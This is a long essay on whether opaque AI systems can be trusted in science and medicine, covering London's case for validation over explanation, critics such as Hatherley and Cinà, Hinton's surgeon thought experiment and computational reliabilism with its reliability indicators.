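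The explanation showed what a family of active molecules had in common, whereas the earlier search had produced individual molecules. A family is more useful to chemists because they can look for other molecules with the shared part and alter the rest of the molecule to make it safer or more effective. The chemists still had to do all the laboratory work, since a piece of a molecule that the network scores highly might do nothing to real bacteria. Comparing the two searches can't show that explanations lead to better drugs, because the later search also had about 17 times as much training data.

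### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, some ideas can be checked so strictly that their source doesn't matter. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, whether a professor or a neural network wrote it.

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems by an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI says that the model found the arguments, people used the model to write them up, and the model then translated each one into Lean (statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). According to Quartz (2026), the write-up runs to 249 pages and the Lean files contain no "sorry",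 the word that marks an unproved step.

Lean would reject a step that did not follow, so it doesn't matter that the same opaque model translated its own arguments. People still have to check that the files add no unjustified axioms and that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians meant. If the formal version of a problem about all whole numbers covered only even ones, Lean would correctly certify a proof of the wrong theorem. But someone can check for this by reading the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

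If a proof has no formal version, someone has to read the whole argument. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems set by mathematicians, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A written proof is still easier to check than a score of 0.9 from CheXNet for a chest X-ray, because the proof's reasoning is on the page and the reader doesn't have to understand the network.

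### Expensive checks and false leads

Most sciences have nothing like Lean, and their checks can be slow and expensive. If each test costs c and a fraction h of the leads are right, a confirmed discovery costs c/h on average. A laboratory needs about 20 tests to find a working chemical when 5% of the candidates work, but only about two when 51 out of 99 do. The comparison is rough, since Stokes and colleagues drew the two sets from different collections, but it shows how an opaque model can pay for itself by ranking what to test. At a hit rate of 1 in 50, a discovery costs an average of $1,000 if each test is a $20 laboratory test and $1 billion if each is a $20 million clinical trial.

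Duede says a network's record is enough to guide which ideas scientists pursue. That is true if the record is better than that of their other sources of ideas, but pursuing one idea takes money and time from others, and people rarely know in advance how often the network's ideas succeed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems its model attempted without success. The number of failures doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month on the model's next suggestion.

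Machine learning can also produce false leads. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that it may find a pattern that holds in a small group of patients but not in the wider population. Explanations can help researchers rule out some false leads. Lang and colleagues showed their redrawn images to a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists, who could recognise makeup or an underexposed X-ray, so that nobody would need to look for a biological cause.

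But explanations can suggest false leads too. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), heat maps of diabetic eye disease highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The paper suggests that women might be more prone to one complication and men to another, but clearly states that this is only a hypothesis. The maps alone would not justify a doctor changing how she screens women.

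### Whether a prediction is a result

Someone might also object that a prediction nobody understands is not yet science. Elizabeth Holm largely agrees, because she says black boxes cannot supply causes or understanding. Duede replies that in cases like the knots, the scientific result is the theorem, and the prediction was only a step towards it.

This reply slightly understates what predictions can show. An AUC of 0.97 on thousands of new patients is good evidence that something in the photographs differs between men and women, even before anyone knows what it is. That is a real but limited finding, and a survey of a million retinas that reported only averages might have missed it. The later measurements were still needed to show that the eyes themselves differ.

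The reply also works only if somebody checks the output. Duede names protein folding as a field where the network's output is the finding. A biologist can treat a predicted protein shape as a suggestion and measure the real one in the laboratory. If she skips the measurement and builds her next experiment on the prediction, she is relying on the network's past accuracy, and she needs an argument that it is good enough.

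## The medical case for validation over explanation

Elizabeth Holm's second case, where the black box gives the best results available, includes tasks such as reading mammograms, in which a missed cancer can be fatal. Her article is too short to defend this case in much detail. A few months earlier, the philosopher Alex John London, also at Carnegie Mellon, had published a much fuller argument for the same conclusion in medicine.

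### London's argument

London begins with the demand he rejects. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout wrote that a program advising doctors must be able to justify its recommendations by sound medical principles, as a human consultant would. London thinks this treats medicine as if it were structural engineering. An engineer knows which loads and materials matter to a bridge, can calculate their effects closely, and can tell a town council why the cheaper design is unsafe. London accepts that such explanations help outsiders to judge experts' decisions and hold them to account. But he thinks doctors are rarely in the engineer's position:

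1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is badly incomplete.
2. Doctors have found treatments that work, and have used them for decades before anyone could explain them.
3. When doctors have trusted a plausible theory ahead of careful tests, they have sometimes done great harm.
4. Doctors' own judgment is often as opaque as a network's.
5. In medicine, therefore, tested accuracy should come before the ability to explain.

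Drug development shows how incomplete medical knowledge is. Someone had a reason to expect each drug to work, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, and half of those that reach the large final trials fail.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. The cardiologist Eric Topol gives electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression as another example. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote his passage in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before arguing against this line of thought.

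London's examples of harm come mostly from cancer treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Only a series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Later, doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, based on another plausible theory that turned out to be wrong. In one trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They had to stop the trial early because more of these people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

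Doctors often have to rely on their own judgment because their patients differ from those in clinical trials. A doctor treating an 85-year-old woman with kidney disease has to estimate how a drug will affect her from results in other people. The doctor may be unable to say what information went into the estimate, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London compares this to a neural network inside the doctor's head. A computer's network has the advantage that researchers can test it on thousands of past cases, measure how often it is wrong and improve it.

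He also doubts that readable models give doctors what they hope for. One model that predicted hospital readmissions treated a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. A doctor who learns this still doesn't know what the negative test indicates or how to prevent a readmission. She may even be worse off if she mistakes a pattern in the records for a cause and acts on it.

The mastectomies and marrow transplants support the argument less directly than London's other evidence. They show that a theory about a disease can't replace a trial. But an interpretable model such as CURB65 doesn't depend on a theory of the disease, and researchers can test it as strictly as any neural network. Someone can therefore want an interpretable model without putting theory ahead of testing, and London's argument against that preference depends on the interpretable model being less accurate.

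### What five percentage points are worth

Suppose 100,000 women attend breast screening and 600 of them have cancer. The table compares an interpretable model with two possible black boxes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 85% | 92% | 510 | 90 | 7,952 |
| Black box, equal specificity | 90% | 92% | 540 | 60 | 7,952 |
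| Black box, lower specificity | 90% | 91% | 540 | 60 | 8,946 |

If the two models have equal specificity, choosing the interpretable one means missing 30 more cancers without reducing false alarms. London has this kind of loss in mind when he writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit to patients.

London objects only to a "blanket" rule favouring simpler models. His wording allows for choosing a simpler model when being able to follow its calculation helps doctors enough to justify the choice. In this example, that understanding would have to help doctors catch at least 30 of the 90 cancers the interpretable model missed, without leading them to dismiss any of its correct alarms.

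The comparison is also harder when specificity differs. Because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, losing one point of specificity produces 994 more false alarms, about 33 for every extra cancer found. The second black box misses fewer cancers than the interpretable model but is wrong about more women overall. Whether it is "more accurate" depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a frightening letter and a second appointment. Finding an extra cancer also doesn't always save a life, because doctors might have cured some of these women later and cannot cure others at all.

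### London's conditions

London attaches demanding conditions to the use of an opaque tool:

- It should have a designated use, much as a drug has listed conditions for which doctors may prescribe it, and regulators should discourage other likely uses.
- Its developers should test it on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real hospitals and patients, and should look for the circumstances in which it stops working.
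- Before it enters practice, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients.
- Hospitals should go on auditing it afterwards, because patients and treatments change.

CheXNet would not meet London's standard on the evidence in its original paper, which reported only an internal validation against radiologists' readings. London asks for more than Elizabeth Holm does because he requires that the tool has been shown in patients to give the best results for the particular use.

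Requiring a designated use addresses the problem with a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients usually got intensive care. London thinks the model could correctly predict who would die under usual treatment, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needed treatment.

He also limits his conclusion to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. He thinks explanations can be a good basis for trusting a decision in structural engineering, so his argument doesn't support using an opaque program to design bridges.

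Continued auditing is difficult because a single clinic sees few cancers. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would see about 60 at the rate used above. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss six of them on average, and one whose sensitivity had slipped to 85% would miss nine. But a tool still working at 90% would miss nine or more by chance in about one year in seven. A clinic could therefore lose the whole five-point advantage without being able to confirm the loss from one year's figures. It would have to pool its results with those of other clinics, but pooling could hide a fault that affected only its own equipment.

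### From accuracy to better health

Hatherley and colleagues apply London's phrase to his own position, arguing that preferring an accurate black box to a less accurate interpretable model may be a "lethal prejudice" because accuracy doesn't help patients until a doctor acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. People are most prone to it when they have expertise in the task, have seen the program make a mistake, or find the program opaque.

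In the screening example, suppose doctors follow up 95% of the interpretable model's correct alarms but only 85% of the black box's. The interpretable model then gets about 485 women with cancer treated, and the black box 459. The black box gets more women treated only if doctors follow up its correct alarms more than about 94% as often as the interpretable model's.

Doctors may also want different things from a tool. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. One pathologist in the second group said it "doesn't have to be very accurate." For these pathologists, knowing why the system flagged an area might matter more than a few points of accuracy.

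London's conditions partly meet this objection. He asks for trials that measure what happens to patients, and their results would reflect any alarms that doctors ignored. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) criticizes London overall but commends him for looking beyond performance in training to such outcomes. If an interpretable model led to fewer deaths in a fair comparison, London would have good reason to choose it.

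The two sides still disagree about what to do before anyone has run that trial. London puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the less accurate model. Hatherley and colleagues think it is often impossible to tell in advance which model will help patients more, so they reject a default in favor of either. Research on algorithm aversion shows that their worry is realistic, but not that patients have fared worse with an accurate black box than they would have with a simpler tool.

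### Explanation as a means

In 2022, McCoy and colleagues reached a conclusion close to London's. They hold that explainability in medical machine learning matters only as far as it helps to achieve something else, such as good performance or trust. They compare it with reasoning about mechanisms in evidence-based medicine, which ranks evidence by how well it guards against bias.

Grote describes the usual ranking of medical evidence, with expert opinion at the bottom, then two kinds of observational study, and randomised trials at or near the top. Randomised trials rank high because randomisation makes patients' characteristics, such as age and severity of illness, statistically independent of the treatment they receive. An explanation of how a drug should act on the body counts for little compared with a good trial. McCoy and colleagues would treat an explanation of how a network reached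 its output in a similar way, and they want researchers to focus on developing better ways to test systems that nobody can explain.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a single "black box problem". She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical method has made an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that treating it as the goal leads them to overlook other ways to achieve those ends.

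The cause of an output may not be a reason to accept it, but the two can be confused. Pedeferri's summary of her paper, also called *Against Interpretability* (2021), compares giving a causal account of a network to answering "why do you think so?" by describing how your neurons are firing. Even a perfect description would give the listener no reason to agree.

Krishnan's complaint about vagueness is weaker against a narrow definition, because anyone can check whether a doctor can work out a CURB65 score by hand. Her point about ends is stronger. In the audits of Facebook's advertising, for example, researchers discovered who was missing out on job advertisements without interpreting the model that delivered them.

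But even if explanation is only a means, people may still need it, just as a car needs brakes to be safe. A hospital can do without explanations only if another method achieves the same end just as well, and that may be true for some ends and not others. For example, counting outcomes by race or sex can reveal discrimination, but a patient can't use those counts to find out whether the system had her correct blood test. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan herself does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

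### Pills and X-ray machines

The appeal to aspirin and lithium is what Grote calls a consistency argument. If doctors may use drugs that nobody can explain once trials show the drugs work, they should judge AI tools by the same standard. The strength of this argument depends on how closely a diagnostic program resembles a drug.

A patient who takes aspirin for a headache knows within hours whether it has worked, but a woman whose cancer the program misses gets the same reassuring letter as a healthy woman and may not learn of the mistake for years. A long trial can detect such errors by following up all participants, but in daily use neither the patient nor her doctor gets a timely warning.

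Grote also notes that researchers often assume a drug trial's results will hold outside it if the trial included the relevant groups of patients. A network's accuracy, however, can fall in another hospital in the same city, because that hospital uses different cameras, records diagnoses differently or serves different patients. Such a difference between the cases used to build a model and those it is later used on is called distribution shift. It makes London's conditions harder to meet, since one good trial can't show that a tool works everywhere. It doesn't refute them, because London asks for tests on varied data and continued auditing for this reason.

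Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs more directly, arguing that an AI system is more like a radiography machine than a pill. They point out that medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. A patient can take a pill at home, but only specialists may operate a radiography machine, and they must know something of its inner workings to control the ways it fails.

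The example is a good one, but it supports a narrower requirement than Cinà and colleagues want. Grote observes that most clinicians could not explain how ultrasound or a CT scanner works. A scanner's operator most needs to know when to distrust the picture, for instance because the patient moved or has a metal implant. Developers could supply similar knowledge about a black box, without anyone having to explain its individual outputs, by testing it on blurred images, unusual patients and different equipment. This is what London means by looking for the circumstances in which the system stops working.

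Validation can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Engineers understand how X-rays pass through metal, so they can predict that an implant will spoil a scan without testing it. They have no such theory for predicting which changes in an image will affect a black-box model. Even if they test the model on blurred images and images with metal, it may still fail because a hospital prints its labels in a different corner. Understanding how the model works could help them think of tests they would not otherwise run.

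Cinà and colleagues similarly argue that trials are slow and expensive, often leave out the kinds of patients doctors treat, and can go out of date quickly, so running one for every black box would be wasteful. Before a trial begins, explanations could help developers discard models that rely on clinically implausible patterns. They also think London's side offers a false choice, since hospitals can demand thorough testing of every tool and decide separately which tools need explaining. A program that speeds up image reconstruction may not need explaining, but one that predicts complications might if doctors are supposed to assess the reasons for its predictions.

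This is persuasive where the interpretable model is just as accurate. But London warns that developers who screen out models current theory cannot explain will lose some that work. The network that identified patients' sex from retinal photographs would have looked implausible to most ophthalmologists, yet it worked. It seems safer to respond to an implausible pattern by designing an extra test than by dropping the model.

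### Explaining how the tool was made

Ratti and Graves accept much of London's argument but think it answers a different question from the one he posed. London asked what would make it reasonable for doctors to trust opaque tools. A single doctor lacks the time and resources to examine a tool's trials, data and intended use, but a regulator has both. Ratti and Graves therefore read London's conditions as advice to a regulator about which tools to approve.

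Ratti and Graves also object to the comparison with drugs. Doctors treat patients with drugs, but they use AI tools, like stethoscopes and scanners, to help them make decisions. Ratti and Graves argue that to judge an instrument, a regulator needs to know how well it performs and whether its makers designed it properly for its purpose. They therefore want an explanation of the design process instead of the network's arithmetic.

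Ratti and Graves divide the process of building a medical model into six stages: choosing the problem, acquiring the data, preparing the data, developing the model, testing it, and monitoring it in use. At each stage, the developers should record their choices and defend the important ones. For a rare disease, for example, they may need to include many more sick patients than a normal population would contain, and they should explain why and what effect this has. If the most complete records come from hospitals in wealthy areas, the developers must choose between plentiful data and data that represent poorer patients. No formula settles that choice, which depends partly on whom they think the tool should serve, so Ratti and Graves want them to state those values openly.

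The pneumonia model's training records reflected the extra care that patients with asthma had received. Someone who asked what the score was for, and whether those records could support that use, might have spotted the problem before any patient depended on the score. Testing the model's accuracy on more records from similar hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because patients with asthma would have received the same extra care there.

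This proposal is practical because companies can record why they chose their data even when nobody understands the network they trained on it. The record can also help outside testers decide where to look. But it covers only what the makers intended and knew, and even a carefully documented network may have learned something they didn't notice. The documents can therefore add to London's tests but not replace them.

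Validation is more complicated when a tool keeps learning after it goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration calls a program "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input. If a program isn't locked, the version a hospital uses next year may differ from the one tested in the trial. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency proposed that developers describe in advance which changes they expect and how they will make them. London's fourth condition, continued auditing, is much more important for tools that can change.

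### Judging people and machines alike

London's remark about the network in the doctor's head is part of a wider argument about double standards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, agree that transparency is desirable but think critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

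One objection is that a doctor can ask a colleague why she recommends a biopsy, but can't ask CheXNet. Zerilli and colleagues point out that the colleague's answer may be unreliable, because people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A radiologist might say that the edge of a lump looked ragged, when she was really swayed by a similar patient last week.

Even so, her answer is useful, because her colleague can look at the edge of the lump. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgment, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgment is good. The radiologist's answer may justify her judgment even if it is false as an explanation. And even without accurate insight into her own brain, she can change her mind if her colleague tells her something she didn't know, such as that the patient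 had an operation there last year.

Doctors can be asked to justify a diagnosis, but a fluent justification can persuade a colleague to accept a wrong one, and in a busy clinic nobody may ask. Some AI systems can now answer questions in ordinary language too, so this ability is not unique to people. The value of the reasons, from a person or a machine, depends on whether someone else can check them against the patient.

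The argument's second premise is also weaker than it looks, because a radiologist and a network may be equally opaque and still go wrong in very different ways. People have long experience of how radiologists err when tired or in a hurry. Grote reports that image networks tend to rely more on textures, such as the effects of lighting, than on shapes, such as the structure of a tumour, while people do the reverse. A change in lighting that no radiologist would notice might therefore mislead the network. Tests designed around human mistakes would miss this, which is a good reason to test machines more widely than people.

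Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, openly defend a double standard in two kinds of situation. As Grote summarises this criticism, a technical system malfunctions because people designed it badly, and they need to be able to examine its technical details to fix it. That is a strong reason to give engineers access to the system, but a weaker reason to give every doctor an explanation of every output.

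Equal treatment could also mean asking more of people. Cinà and colleagues say that if medicine has tolerated treatments it cannot explain, this may be a fault to correct rather than a precedent. London could agree that more understanding would be welcome, but he asks what doctors should do for patients in the meantime.

### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the case for accuracy on Twitter with a hypothetical choice. He asked readers to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

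If 100 patients choose the AI surgeon, ten more of them will be cured than if they choose the human. Most people would find it hard to tell those ten that they must die because nobody could explain the AI. The example holds everything else fixed, so it shows that there is a limit to how many lives an explanation is worth. This is enough to reject an absolute rule against black boxes in medicine.

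Hinton's example is simpler than real choices. He treats the cure rate as known, but the purpose of all London's conditions is to establish it. His AI surgeon also completes the treatment, whereas a model like CheXNet produces a number that a doctor may misread or ignore. He leaves out the options of an interpretable system that cures 89% of patients and a human surgeon working with the AI. He also counts only cures, but a singer with throat cancer might accept a somewhat lower chance of survival to keep her voice, and she would want to discuss that with someone before the operation.

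An average cure rate can also hide how well a surgeon does with a particular kind of patient. Suppose nine patients in ten have a common form of the cancer and the AI cures 95% of them, but it cures only 45% of patients with a rare form. Its overall cure rate is still 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, a patient with the rare form nearly doubles her chances by choosing the human. She can see this from the results for patients like her, without an explanation of how the AI works. But someone must have reported the results for each form separately, and the AI must have operated on enough patients with the rare form to give a reliable cure rate.

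## Reliability as a ground for trust without insight

London defends opaque tools in medicine largely by pointing out that doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons. This precedent leaves open why a machine's good record gives a doctor any reason to believe its next output. One answer comes from process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1979.

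### Goldman's espresso machine

According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the example of Peter, who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because he has counted. Counting small numbers almost always gives the right answer, so Peter's belief is justified even if he has never wondered why counting works. A reliable process can sometimes fail, and one lucky success does not make a process reliable.

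Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A reliable machine and an unreliable one may make equally good cups today, but the owner of the reliable machine has a better chance of a good cup tomorrow. A true belief from a reliable process has the same advantage over a lucky guess, because the process will probably be right again.

The owner of an espresso machine may not know whether it is reliable. Suppose a reliable machine makes good espresso 95% of the time and an unreliable one 30%, and she initially thinks the two are equally likely. One good cup raises the probability that hers is reliable to 76%, and five in a row raise it to over 99%. Reliability is a fact about the machine, and its record is her evidence of it. A hospital that buys an opaque program needs the same sort of evidence.

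### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, such as the programs scientists use to imitate an epidemic. If a researcher could believe a result only after checking every step behind it, she could never believe a large simulation, because it goes through far more steps than anyone can check. Durán and Formanek compare this with a problem in mathematics. Nobody can inspect every whole number, yet mathematicians prove statements about all of them by general methods such as induction. Computational reliabilism is meant to supply general grounds for believing computations that nobody can inspect. Its definition is short:

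If S's belief in p results from m, then S's belief in p is justified.

Here S is a person, p is a claim about the results of a simulation, and m is a reliable simulation. S doesn't have to understand what m does. Durán and Jongsma extend the definition to medical AI with an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer. If dose-AI is reliable, a doctor is justified in believing that the dose it gives is right.

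Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one point. In the standard version of his theory, nobody needs reasons to think a process is reliable, as long as it is reliable. Durán and Formanek want a theory that makes sense of the effort scientists put into testing their simulations. On their account, a researcher may believe a result without checking its steps, but if she claims that a test shows the simulation to be reliable, she must have reasons to trust the test. The same goes for whatever the simulation depends on. For example, if the program supplying its random numbers produces numbers with a hidden pattern, nobody should trust the results. Trust therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and they concede in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends.

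### Four indicators, applied to dose-AI

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and later papers call these sources reliability indicators. Durán and Jongsma only sketch dose-AI, so the details used here to apply the indicators are invented.

The first indicator is verification and validation. Verification means checking that a program correctly computes what its makers intended. Suppose dose-AI's network chooses an amount of drug per square metre of body surface, and ordinary code converts this into a total dose. A patient who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg has a body surface of about 1.8 square metres, so at 100 mg per square metre she should get about 180 mg. If the code mistook her weight in pounds, 154, for kilograms, it would prescribe about 270 mg. Testers can catch this by comparing the program's answers with ones worked out by hand. They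 can't verify the network this way, because nobody wrote down the equations it is supposed to solve. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that some indicators need adjusting for AI, but do not work out how.

Validation compares a model's outputs with what actually happens. A hospital could validate dose-AI by following patients who received the recommended doses and counting severe side effects and tumours that shrank. It would learn more from this than from comparing the doses with those its oncologists chose, which would measure only agreement, and the oncologists might be wrong. Someone must also decide how accurate the model needs to be for its intended use, since a 5% error may be harmless with one drug and dangerous with another.

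The second indicator is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results they share. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented whole populations linked by travel. The simulations closely agreed on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10% on how many people would catch the disease, which the researchers traced to the second model's assumption that people mix evenly. If several differently built versions of dose-AI all recommended lower doses for patients with weak kidneys, that would suggest that the pattern was not produced by the design of one model. But versions trained on the same faulty records could all make the same mistake. Robustness analysis also has a second step, finding the shared structure that produces the shared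 result, which is hard with networks that nobody can interpret.

The third indicator is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, both of the system itself and of the techniques used to build it. Dose-AI would gain some support if the same kind of network had worked well in similar tasks, but less if it had succeeded only in tasks unlike dosing. Failures are informative too. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) cites Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave patients overdoses of radiation. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop an overdose. A hospital considering dose-AI could check for each of these faults without understanding the network.

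The fourth indicator is expert knowledge. Experts choose a system's assumptions and decide what range of results is plausible. Oncologists could set a maximum for each drug and question any dose that looked odd. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak indicator in most fields because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Jongsma give it more prominence in medicine, where experts often make the final decision.

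### The regress argument

Critics of black boxes want transparency instead. Durán and Jongsma use this word for methods in which a second algorithm makes the workings of the first understandable. Suppose dose-AI recommends a low dose, and a second program attributes this to the patient's poor kidney function. The doctor now has a belief about how dose-AI works, but the second program might have left out a variable that mattered or grouped patients misleadingly. She needs a reason to think its explanation is correct. If the only good reason is that someone can follow the second program, and that program is opaque too, a third program will have to explain the second, and so on without end.

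The argument applies to post hoc explanations but not to interpretable models. A doctor who uses CURB65 adds up the points herself, with no second algorithm in between, so no regress arises. Durán and Jongsma separately question whether building interpretable models would defeat the purpose of having AI. The seizure score 2HELPS2B, which was produced by machine learning, shows that this worry about performance doesn't always apply.

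The argument is weaker than it looks even against post hoc explanations. The explanation is sometimes a short, readable decision tree, and the only doubt is whether it matches the black box. People can partly test this by running both on thousands of cases. If the tree gives the same dose as dose-AI in 98% of them, a doctor has good reason to use the tree to predict what dose-AI will recommend, although the two may arrive at the dose in different ways. Her reason is the tree's record, which is the same kind of support that a reliabilist accepts for dose-AI itself.

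Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that computational reliabilism does not inherit the regress. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote about the chain of reliable processes. They could better defend their view by pointing out that tests of dose-AI can end in outcomes people can observe without the program's help, such as the number of patients with severe side effects. A claim about why the network chose a dose is much harder to check, because nobody can determine the real reason from the network's weights.

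Durán and Jongsma's original article includes transparency in its list of indicators and even calls it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. If they meant "necessary" strictly, a black box could never qualify as reliable without transparency, which would contradict their main claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it. They more plausibly mean that a good explanation adds support where one exists. They leave the details to later work.

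### Why accuracy is not the only indicator

Durán's 2025 paper sorts the indicators into three families:

- technical performance, including error rates, the quality of the data and how well the system copes with change
- scientific practice, meaning how well the system incorporates expert knowledge and accepted concepts and theories
- the social construction of reliability, meaning the debates, replications and tests through which communities accept or reject a system's outputs

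Durán argues that the first family is not enough, using the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people with no convictions from people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán accepts that the network could sort these photographs, but denies that its output could justify believing that a person was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network drew on no research about either.

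This argument is awkward for a reliabilist. If the network could identify criminals correctly almost every time, the resulting beliefs would be justified under Goldman's theory, whether or not they fitted any theory of crime. The other two families make more sense as evidence about whether a test result will hold up elsewhere. Wu and Zhang showed that their network could tell one set of photographs from another, but research on crime gives strong reasons to doubt that it would do as well on strangers in another country with different laws.

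Durán illustrates the third family with BenevolentAI, a system that searched research papers and drug data and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Some doctors warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, especially if their immune systems were already weak. The team that had used the system largely agreed, and the debate helped establish which patients the suggestion was acceptable for. But researchers could also test the drug itself, so this case is close to Duede's account of discovery, in which the justification doesn't depend on the network.

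Doctors seldom leave a decision entirely to a machine. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) therefore treat the person and the AI system as one process and ask when a patient or regulator may trust its results. One indicator they propose is complementarity, meaning that the two together make fewer errors than either alone. Suppose oncologists get 10% of doses wrong, dose-AI gets 8% wrong, and oncologists using dose-AI get 5% wrong. A patient could reasonably treat that record as a reason to trust the dose she receives.

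Complementarity is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliability. If oncologists were wrong 40% of the time, dose-AI 35% and the two together 30%, they would achieve complementarity but still be dangerous. If dose-AI never made mistakes, patients could safely rely on it even though nobody could improve on it. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone.

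### Indicators that conflict

None of these papers settles what a hospital should do when the indicators disagree. Suppose dose-AI has done well in validation at three hospitals, but senior oncologists think its doses for frail patients are too high. Durán and Formanek usually rank validation above expert opinion, but say they cannot measure how much stronger it is. They also give expert opinion a larger role in climate science, where validation data are scarce.

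In their reply to commentators, Durán and Jongsma say they never intended a fixed list or ranking of indicators. They say that people can add indicators and rank them, and that trust comes in degrees. Durán similarly holds that an indicator's weight depends on how and where people use the system, and admits that he has not resolved conflicts between indicators.

That is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands a formula, since doctors also weigh conflicting evidence about drugs without one. But it makes the theory less useful in practice. Under the theory, a doctor may believe dose-AI if it is reliable, and the hospital's dispute is about whether it is. London's conditions, such as testing in varied hospitals and continued auditing, would give the hospital more guidance.

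### A good average and one patient

Suppose dose-AI is right for 97% of patients overall but only 60% of those with severe kidney disease. A doctor treating one of these patients could describe the process that produced the dose as "dose-AI", which is reliable, or as "dose-AI used on a patient with severe kidney disease", which is unreliable. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem, and it affects process reliabilism as a whole.

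Durán says that a reliable instrument must usually succeed over an appropriate range of cases, and that some systems are reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Ferrario and colleagues ask for results broken down by subgroup. Such a breakdown would reveal the problem with kidney disease, but it can't help a patient whose combination of illnesses is too rare to test.

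As another remedy, Grote proposes in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* that the system estimate how uncertain it is about each case. Suppose dose-AI is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 32 of its 50 errors. Doctors who recheck only the marked cases would then have a chance to catch those 32 errors while looking at a tenth of the cases.

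Durán and Jongsma accept uncertainty estimates as a further indicator, but only in combination with others. This caution is justified because the estimates also come from a process that people may be unable to follow. A network can assign high certainty to wrong answers about patients unlike those it was trained on. But an uncertainty estimate is easier to check against results than a heat map, because people can count how often the system is right when it reports 90% certainty. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a framework from MIT researchers that adds self-monitoring to existing medical models. It flags cases where a model's certainty is higher than the evidence supports and suggests further tests or a specialist.

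### When the doctor and the system disagree

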